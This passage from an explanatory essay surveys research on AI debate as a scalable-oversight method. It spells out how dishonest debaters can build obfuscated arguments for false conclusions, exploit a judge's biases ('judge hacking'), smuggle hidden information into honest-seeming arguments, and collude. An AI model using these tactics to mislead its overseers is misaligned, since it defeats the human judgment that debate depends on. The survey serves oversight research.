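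### Human judgment as a black box

Debate uses two systems, although Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted system. The proof turns true and false into algebra and tests the system's claims at randomly chosen numbers, so the checker must evaluate each step of the computation on inputs that are neither true nor false. A human supervisor's judgment can't be evaluated on such inputs. She can say whether a strength figure suits its purpose, but there is no fact about what she would say if the number 17 replaced a "yes" in the question.

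For this reason, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving now works, argues that a proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A result relativizes if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever is inside. Unlike Shamir's theorem, the theorems about debate relativize, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one question, which the judge then puts to the box. The requirement is a rule of thumb, and meeting it isn't enough to make a protocol safe.

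Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept the requirement but show that one system is sometimes enough. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single system can't be enough for every computation with a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the checker would have to verify them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, so the checker can test a sample. If 1 percent of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, one of their protocols needs on the order of a hundred checks, however long the computation is.

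They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn isn't worth much. But some important conclusions are that fragile. If a single note among ten thousand entries overturns the dam report, a hundred random checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it, while a challenger that knows about the note can go straight to it.

Chen and colleagues repeat the objection that debate assumes a truthful debater, and add that it assumes the two debaters are equally able. The second objection applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can beat a much more powerful opponent if it can carry out the whole computation itself.

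### What the proofs establish

Each theorem assumes that there is a computation whose every step the judge can check, but an engineer's forty years of experience may not reduce to such steps. Most of the theorems also assume that the debaters can find this computation, by giving them unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate proves that the honest debater can find it, but only where that debater can write out the whole computation in steps a human can check.

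The proofs also assume that the judge can recognize what is correct, although only for a single step. In the oracle model, human judgment defines the right answer, so an error that most raters share counts as the truth. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists systematic human error among the open problems and describes all current debate protocols as "insufficient in at least some way". Unlike the oracle model, other models allow the judge to make mistakes.

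The theorems show that a limited judge can settle a long argument, provided the other assumptions hold. Each extra round narrows the dispute, and the judge rules only on the final step, so a longer debate can't tire or confuse her.

None of these proofs shows that reinforcement learning will find the honest strategy. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debater that always wins with true statements has some freedom in what it says. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that uses probabilities, A can alter each one slightly without losing. They show that A can use this to convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary debate, a debater arguing that a dam is sound could win honestly while choosing and ordering its facts so that the supervisor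 also comes to distrust a particular contractor.

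## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Most theorems about debate assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and so can find any false step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe experiments with human debaters, who lacked that advantage. People who knew a fair amount of physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little. Many of the first judges, who came from an online labor site, paid poor attention or reasoned badly, so Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

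The debaters looked for ways to win while arguing the dishonest side, and when one worked, the researchers changed the rules to block it. This went well until they found a trick that no rule seemed to block.

### Tricks that new rules could block

Early on, a debater with a flaw in its argument would evade criticism by pretending that it referred to something else, or by replying that the real flaw was in the other side's argument. A judge who doesn't understand the physics can't tell which complaint to pursue, but the debaters can. The new rules made them list separate claims and objections, and let either debater give up a small part of its score to choose which objection to pursue. An honest debater regains those points when the dispute reaches a real mistake, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without ever finding one.

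Other dishonest arguments used only true claims that together gave a false impression. The supervisor of the dam might hear that the engineers tested the foundation concrete and that the samples were strong. Both claims are true, but they don't show that the foundation is strong today. An honest debater who must attack one of the claims has nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims support, and debaters could argue over that instead.

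Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one problem, debaters argued about how melting icebergs would affect the water level, depending on what was trapped inside them. Barnes recalled in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument, and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The remedy was to cross-examine a separate copy of the debater. People can't be copied, so in one version the questions went to a teammate who had read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

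Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose an honest debater says something is 98 percent likely, which is correct, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The researchers replaced winning and losing with a score for accuracy, under which an overconfident debater loses more in the two cases where the event doesn't happen than it gains in the other 98.

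### The trick they could not block

That trick was the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion. Both sides know the argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them, but finding them is believed to be infeasible. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, and offers the test's result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because if it could do so reliably, it could factor the number.

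The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof of the test also contains an error, though it can't find the error either. The judge now has two arguments, each opposed by a debater who is sure it contains an error but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano think this example wouldn't cause trouble in practice because it is too easy to spot. The honest debater can explain that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent who had found a real error could have shown it. Judges could also learn to distrust such arguments. The danger is in cases where the honest debater has no such explanation, or the judge can't follow it.

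They describe how a debater can produce those cases. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say, that would support its answer if true, and that has about an even chance of being true when the answer is false. It then defends that subclaim the same way, and so on. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever it wants.

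The recipe works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A whose truth nobody knows, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but the opponent can't tell which. Two more unknown statements split these into four claims, of which one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

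Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they studied, including one about a ball on a string and one about a train on a circular track. Their honest arguments looked uncomfortably similar to these. Two honest arguments that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 claims each. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, about 100 percent against 96. To favor the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim, which the researchers say is probably unreasonable.

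### What twenty checks can establish

Suppose the case for the dam has 1,000 steps and the supervisor has time to check 20, chosen at random. She has a 2 percent chance of finding the error if one step is false, and about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one if 100 are false. The table also shows how confident she should be that the case has no false steps after she checks 20 and finds none, if she began by thinking it equally likely that the case had no false steps or had the number in the first column.

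| False steps in 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Confidence after 20 clean checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 50.5% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 55% | About 260 |
| 100 | 88% | 89% | 29 |

An argument is fragile if a single false step can overturn its conclusion, and robust if overturning it takes many false steps. A supervisor can check a robust argument by sampling steps at random, as with Chen and colleagues' robust computations. For a fragile argument, the supervisor needs someone who can point to the false step. In debate, the opposing debater is supposed to do this, but can't when the argument is obfuscated.

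An honest but fragile argument and a dishonest one look nearly identical to the judge. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one. Either way, one debater tells her that errors are too unlikely to worry about, and the other tells her that there is probably one somewhere.

A judge can't reliably recognize a dishonest argument by its style, because honest arguments can also be long and differ from the reasoning that led anyone to the belief. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts she trusts from experience, then has to build a much longer argument for someone who lacks that experience. Barnes gives the example of a physicist who feels that an opponent's approach is making a problem messier than it needs to be. The feeling may be good evidence, but it's hard to defend to a judge who hasn't solved hundreds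 of similar problems.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters have the resources to check it or if it is robust enough for random checks. In complexity-theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time let the judge decide only problems in the class MA, rather than the PSPACE problems that unlimited debaters made possible. In MA, short for Merlin and Arthur, a powerful but untrustworthy Merlin hands over a complete proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers.

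A reader suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote short passages from each other's. Barnes replied that this is close to how she would run debate in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down. There is also much less need for debate when arguments are that short, because a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

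Amplification has the same problem. Barnes describes its version as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A person sees sensible subquestions and confident replies, and correctly combines the replies into a wrong answer. To distinguish this from a good decomposition with a right answer, she may have to check the whole tree of subquestions, which amplification was meant to make unnecessary.

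The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes told AXRP that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had written some, looked them over and judged that people could get good at it with practice, but nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less obviously useful in ordinary free-text debates, where a dishonest debater had many easier ones, and little of it appeared in later debates with human judges. The logical construction shows that such arguments exist, but we don't know how often a debater can build one about a practical subject such as a dam or a drug.

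### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out its whole argument, which may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to keep the shorter, branching kind of debate. The second debater invents a problem similar to the one its opponent relies on, whose answer it already knows. Against the RSA-2048 argument, it could multiply two primes of its own and ask which range contains a factor. If the opponent can't answer, there is little reason to believe its claims about RSA-2048. This works in some of the cases the essay covers and fails in others.

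In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) instead let the second debater report that it can't locate the flaw. They call the first debater the prover and the second the estimator.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the correct answer being yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
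4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

The prover wins points from the estimator by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the estimator's earlier probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, its probability is compared with the judge's ruling.

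Suppose the case for the dam rests on ten subclaims that all have to be true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. In the older kind of debate, the challenger has to pick one, and nine times out of ten it picks a true one and loses. The estimator can instead say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true, but that one of the ten is certainly false. If the prover calls one estimate too low, it gains 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 in the tenth. On average it gains nothing, so obfuscating the argument doesn't help it.

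By the main theorem, an honest prover that has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up can secure a certain minimum average payoff against any estimator, however powerful. If a prover sometimes answers wrongly, an estimator with only moderately more computation can hold the prover's average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover gets right. A prover therefore maximizes its average payoff by answering correctly.

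An argument is ρ-stable if misjudging the probability of every subclaim by up to *e* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × *e*. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, the question is whether most published studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favorable. To remove the majority, a dishonest estimator has to cast doubt on 100 of the 400, so it must misjudge the favorable studies by an average of 25 percentage points. That makes ρ equal to 4. If the conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, and the estimator can deny a true conclusion outright by misjudging each subclaim by only 10 points.

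These errors shrink at every level, so training needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates before the reward is informative, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, that means about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. When ρ is 10, training is no better than picking branches at random in a tree where every claim splits into ten.

An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose, even if both debaters know the argument is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they see no way to distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They also think people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That is reasonable for a review of drug studies, but it would exclude many engineering arguments. The dam depends on its foundation, drainage and spillway all holding, and each of those depends on several other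 things.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator of moderate size exists, without guaranteeing that ordinary training would find it. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. The bound on the estimator's size also grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. This growth is a problem because an argument is usually most stable when it rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

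The first version of the theorem, from 2025, contained an error. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others. Three of the paper's current authors found the mistake and repaired the proof by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

### What an experiment would have to show

In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes said the mathematics of the 2025 version impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case based on debate, asked why not, since a dishonest prover could no longer benefit from obfuscation. Barnes answered that a judge could always have prevented that by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the difficulty was doing so without also throwing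 out honest arguments, and that the new protocol didn't solve the examples in her original work.

She saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscation may be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because people who know something can usually give a short, stable argument for it. Perhaps her own honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that researchers might design a protocol that reveals whether the debaters *would* know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. A judge could then trust the proof of the primality test while rejecting the claims about factors.

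Experiments could test the first hope, and Barnes and Geoffrey Irving largely agreed on how. Irving thought that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation at all. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard of success, such as reaching the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and too shallow to leave much room for a thousand-step argument.

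Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps won't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about what makes a proof natural, which is closer to the judgment people want from an AI research adviser. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving raise a related doubt, that judges may be unable to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent of each other.

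Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, for example two copies of one model. A stronger prover could steer the debate through arguments that the estimator can't counter.

### Errors in real proofs

Mathematics gives some evidence of how fragile long arguments are, because computers have now checked several very long proofs in full. People or AI systems write these proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a program to verify every step. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company Axiom Math had dozens of AI agents translate it into Lean, which took 24 days and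 43.1 million lines of code.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems in the published proof were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. It also reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. If each was on a separate page, a reader who checked 20 random pages would have had less than a 5 percent chance of coming across any of them.

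The most serious flaw was in the proof of a component called the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but filling an earlier and far larger gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

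The written proof was therefore fragile, and experts overlooked a false step in it for forty years. The theorem was much more secure, since mathematicians could repair every flaw in the proof. This is encouraging for mathematics, but less so for debate. A challenger who said in 2000 that the proof contained an error they couldn't locate would have been right, even though the argument was honest and the theorem was true. A challenger who located the error and used it to argue against the theorem would have been right about the step, but a judge who ruled on that step alone would have rejected a true claim.

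The classification is also a favorable case, because specialists studied it for decades and nobody was trying to hide anything. A debater who follows Barnes and Christiano's recipe starts from a false conclusion, so the argument can't be repaired.

Some errors do invalidate the result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an AI model reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. The cause was a sign error. The three are 0.4 percent of the manuscripts, but that figure counts only errors that led to a withdrawal, so we can't use it to estimate how many manuscripts are wrong.

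### What a proof checker adds

According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about Lean, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. About 45 percent of all the manuscripts did. A program that checks every step catches the single false claim among 1,024 as surely as it would catch a glaring error or a hundred errors, even if nobody knows where to look. The supervisor's 20 random checks become 1,000, and her confidence no longer depends on how hard her opponent worked to hide the flaw.

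This doesn't get around the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, because someone still has to write out the complete argument, as Merlin does for Arthur. But a complete argument can now be much longer, since AI agents can write 43 million lines in under a month and a computer can read them. Computers can therefore check fragile arguments that are far too long for any person to check, as long as someone can state them formally.

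People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The relevant definitions for the classification take up about 5,600 lines. Some of them define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that affected the soundness of its checks.

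Still, 5,600 lines of definitions are much less to read than 43 million lines of proof, and the reader knows which lines matter. For the dam, a checker could establish that thirty years of safety follows from the stated strengths, loads and equations, but not that a figure from fresh test cylinders still describes the concrete after it has aged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols use machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. The plan depends on the remaining questions having stable arguments, and nobody yet knows how many do.

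## Models of debate before a judge who makes mistakes

Most proofs about debate need a judge who rules correctly on the final step. Economists studied a similar problem decades before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. Courts and regulators depend on information from parties who want a particular decision, and people often assume that competition between those parties brings out everything relevant. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) worked out the conditions under which this assumption holds.

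In these models, the parties can hide facts but can't forge them. A shrewd decision-maker may then need only one party to learn the truth. Suppose a builder knows a dam's safety score, from 1 to 10, and can show a certificate of it. A builder with a 10 will show it, so a buyer who sees no certificate should assume the score is 9 or less. A builder with a 9 will then show the certificate too, and the same reasoning continues down to 1. This works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists, knows what the builder wants, and draws the right conclusion from silence.

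Competition doesn't generally rescue a buyer who is naive or poorly informed. It can if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because each has a reason to show what the other hides. The result needs four conditions:

- The parties can't forge facts.
- Whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the requirement.
- That party has the evidence.
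- The decision-maker understands the evidence when she sees it.

Debate tries to secure the first two conditions by requiring genuine quotations and rewarding debaters for defending opposite sides. The other two are close to findability and recognition. The first condition matters a good deal because, when parties can misreport but lose something by doing so, even two well-informed rivals may reveal only part of the truth.

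### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

A judge with limited time can't take in every fact that two debaters might reveal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this limit with "feature debates". The world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and both debaters know every value. The answer to the question depends on some of the features and also lies between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).

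1. Each debater states an answer.
2. They take turns revealing the value of one feature, until each has revealed *N*.
3. The judge works out the answer she now expects.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that expectation wins by the difference in distance.

Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, reasoning that the judge could check a disputed feature and punish the liar. Their judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but she ignores that the debaters chose what to show her. Milgrom and Roberts would call her well informed but unsophisticated.

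If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate favors the truth, because the honest debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on one more, the debate can fail badly. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. All three are up, so the lamp is on and the right answer is 1. The judge can't see the lamp and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

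Each debater has two turns. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals two switches, while its opponent answers ½ and reveals irrelevant features. The correct answer still depends entirely on the third switch, so the judge's expectation stays at ½, which matches the opponent's answer, and the honest debater loses by ½. With three turns each, the honest debater could reveal all three switches and win by ½. In the shorter debate, the only optimal strategy for either side is to answer ½, which is wrong.

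The same debate becomes unstable if the judge starts with a different belief. If she thinks each switch has only a 5 percent chance of being up, her initial probability that the lamp is on is about 14 percent. She then learns, one switch at a time, that they are all up. Her probability rises to about 90 percent after the first statement, falls to 5 percent after the second and reaches 100 percent after the third, so she is confident each time even though she is wrong after the second.

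Other questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a dam is safe only if ten parts are all sound, and the judge thinks each part is as likely to be unsound as sound. If the defender has five turns and shows that one part is sound in each, the judge's probability that the dam is safe rises only to 1 in 32. The challenger just has to avoid mentioning the other five parts. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing that an inspector once recorded a leak, which forces the honest debater to use one or more turns showing that someone repaired it.

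Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, so that each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Even then, a short debate can mislead the judge. Suppose ten facts each double the odds of the true answer and two facts each divide them by eight. Starting from even odds, the complete evidence favors the truth by 16 to 1. But after each side has revealed two facts, the odds are 16 to 1 against the truth. The dishonest debater then has no facts left, and the odds return to even once the honest debater has revealed six. A seventh fact is enough for the judge to favor the true answer, though the odds reach 16 to 1 only after all ten. The honest debater can choose any seven of its ten facts, so the judge can reach the same correct verdict after hearing different facts.

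Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting problems by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the reversal moves the judge's final belief by 40 percentage points, optimal debaters can settle on an answer at least 20 points from the truth.

### Learning from verdicts

The debaters in these models already know how the judge will respond to each argument, whereas debaters in training have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an online learning problem, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and improves from feedback. In each round, the Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, the Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. At the start, the debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one, and they never see the true answers.

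A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false. A misjudged round is one in which the judge gives a different verdict than an ideal judge would have given after the same arguments. A round can be a mistake without being misjudged, because even an ideal judge may accept a false answer if the Responder argues badly.

Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best pair of cooperating debaters may have to make when no round is misjudged. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of possible judges, *k* misjudged rounds force every learner to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. Roughly speaking, each misjudged round can add as many mistakes as learning the task from scratch.

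In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each answer, and *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of *k*. Take 10,000 rounds with *d* = 10 and 1 percent of the feedback wrong, so *k* is 100. Leaving out constant factors, an ordinary learner makes about 140 mistakes and a debate learner 1,000. With more rounds and the same share of wrong feedback, the ordinary learner's error rate falls toward 1 percent, while the debate learner's can stay near 10 percent. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16*dk*, but in this example that limit is 16,000, which is uninformative because there are only 10,000 rounds.

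These are worst cases, using sets of judges built to be difficult, and real training may go better. But the result undermines the hope that a judge who is right 99 percent of the time will produce a model that is right about as often.

The bound holds even when the debaters cooperate, and Lechner and colleagues give a case where cooperation seems to matter a lot. The debaters know that the answer to every question is "no", except for one special question whose answer they don't know. For each of the other questions, only one of two possible arguments will convince the judge whatever the Responder says, and the Proposer can't tell which. Cooperating debaters answer "no" every time, don't mind losing the arguments, and learn the special answer from the first verdict on it, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters who each follow an optimal worst-case strategy can be wrong in half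 of all rounds.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. An opposed Proposer can't guarantee losing fewer than half of its debates, so a strategy that gives the wrong special answer for half the rounds still counts as optimal. A Proposer that remembered the first verdict would also make at most one mistake. The example shows that worst-case play is too loose a standard to ensure learning, and that rivalry itself causes little of the failure.

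The usual reward for winning has the same looseness. A Responder facing a perfect Proposer loses every round whatever it does, so by the worst-case standard all its strategies are equally good, including agreeing with everything. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, debaters that are optimal by this standard can leave the Proposer wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. When the researchers count only the rounds that the Responder could have won, the expected total number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

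Lechner and colleagues suggest training debaters to cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also choose collaboration, because debate rewards whatever persuades the judge. But Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters already share the goal of being right, and debate exists because nobody knows how to ensure that a model has that goal. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters whose interests are not opposed may collude: "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me."

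### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

Lechner and colleagues fix the number of misjudged rounds in advance, but a debater that gets better at persuasion may find ways to cause more of them. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, an essay based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, explains this worry by comparing debate to a market. Competition brings the price of a lollipop down to the cost of making it. If people expect three times as much pleasure from lollipops as they get, the market is still efficient, but it makes too many. Competition between debaters likewise produces the most persuasive arguments, and these favor the truth only where the truth is more persuasive. Sufficiently skilled debaters trained with a biased judge will exploit any gap between what is true and what persuades the judge.

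The essay adds that a simple falsehood may take a textbook to refute, which gives the dishonest side a whole textbook to attack. One commenter called this a strength of debate, since longer arguments contain more steps that could be wrong. That is a fair point about arguments in general, but it doesn't help when the short argument is the false one.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that an opponent's exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes the flaw. In 2018 Irving and colleagues left open whether debate would work on moral questions where the judge is biased.

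The essay concludes that debate is a guarantee only if a judge would never prefer a false argument to the correct reply. That seems right, and no human judge will meet this standard. Still, a biased judge may do better hearing both debaters than hearing only one. Suppose the judge in the earlier example, which has ten facts on one side and two on the other, starts out 8 to 1 against the true answer. If she hears only the dishonest debater, she ends up 512 to 1 against the truth. If an honest opponent has time to present all ten facts, she ends up 2 to 1 in favor of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar contrast in people, whose accuracy rose after debate but not after consultancy.

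A more biased judge, who starts out 32 to 1 against the truth, ends up 2 to 1 against it after the same full debate. The opponent has made her much less confident, but her verdict is still wrong, and a model trained on her verdicts would learn to defend the falsehood. An opponent therefore reduces the number of questions on which a model can win by lying, but some remain. When a model learns to exploit those, researchers call it judge hacking.

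### Errors that judges share

Using more judges can reduce mistakes, but only if the judges don't all make the same ones. If nine judges each err 20 percent of the time, independently, their majority errs about 2 percent of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority still errs 20 percent of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. When *K* judges each have error rate ε and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is proportional to

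ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

At ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, which is roughly what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found for a panel of language models. Established methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when given the correct answers. Using many copies of one model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of only Qwen3 models.

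Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) consider what this means for debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they predict that when most jurors share a bias, voting preserves the error and a larger jury doesn't help. They also think a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater could bring is crucial. A jury that is right about 98 percent of ordinary claims offers little protection if the debater can steer every dispute toward the other 2 percent. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

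A jury can be protected against a few bad members. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge can shift a simple average of scores by any amount, while a more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. That guarantee doesn't cover a bias that most people share, because such a bias would corrupt more than half the panel.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to structure debate so that judges' systematic errors do less damage. He treats human judgment as an oracle that the protocol consults at the ends of the debate's branches. Designers can then choose when to consult it, whether to include counterarguments and how to train the judges. He expects this to solve only part of the problem.

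### Questioning a single system

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person can verify an AI system's answer by asking it questions, with no opponent. The main example is a conference schedule that the system claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organizer lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. She then repeatedly picks a requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

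If the schedule has a conflict and the list contains ten requirements, each draw has at least a 1 in 10 chance of finding the conflict, whatever the system answers. The organizer may also make errors. Let *r* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the chance that she performs it correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − *cr*. She keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/(1 − *cr*) after each pass. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it if the score reaches 20. She will accept a false claim at most 5 percent of the time, however the system adapts its answers.

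More checks also give her more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem, assuming the system answers every question adequately.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Chance that she checks correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
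| 1 in 10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 302 | 5% |

The method therefore works best with a few powerful checks that are easy to perform. Splitting a review into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes easier by enough to make up for having more of them. Follow-up questions can guide the organizer toward suspicious entries, but they count as evidence only if she mixes in random draws or has some other known chance of catching a false claim.

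A dam report has no complete list of requirements to draw from, and nobody knows the chance that a question about the concrete would expose a false conclusion. The guarantee also requires *c* to hold after any answer the system might give. If the system can find a wording that makes the organizer misread a table, the guarantee no longer applies, even if she is usually accurate.

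## Experiments with human judges

Barnes and Christiano used human judges to look for weaknesses in the rules of debate. Most later experiments measure how often a judge picks the right one of two answers. Researchers can compare that figure with three different things:

- Comparing debate with consultancy shows what the opposing debater adds.
- Comparing debate with the judge alone shows whether the arguments help her at all.
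- Comparing debate with trusting the model shows whether her verdict is better than the answer an AI system gives when nobody assigns it a side.

Debate can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For example, if consultancy misleads the judge, debate can beat it even when she learns nothing from the debate.

### Debates about a story

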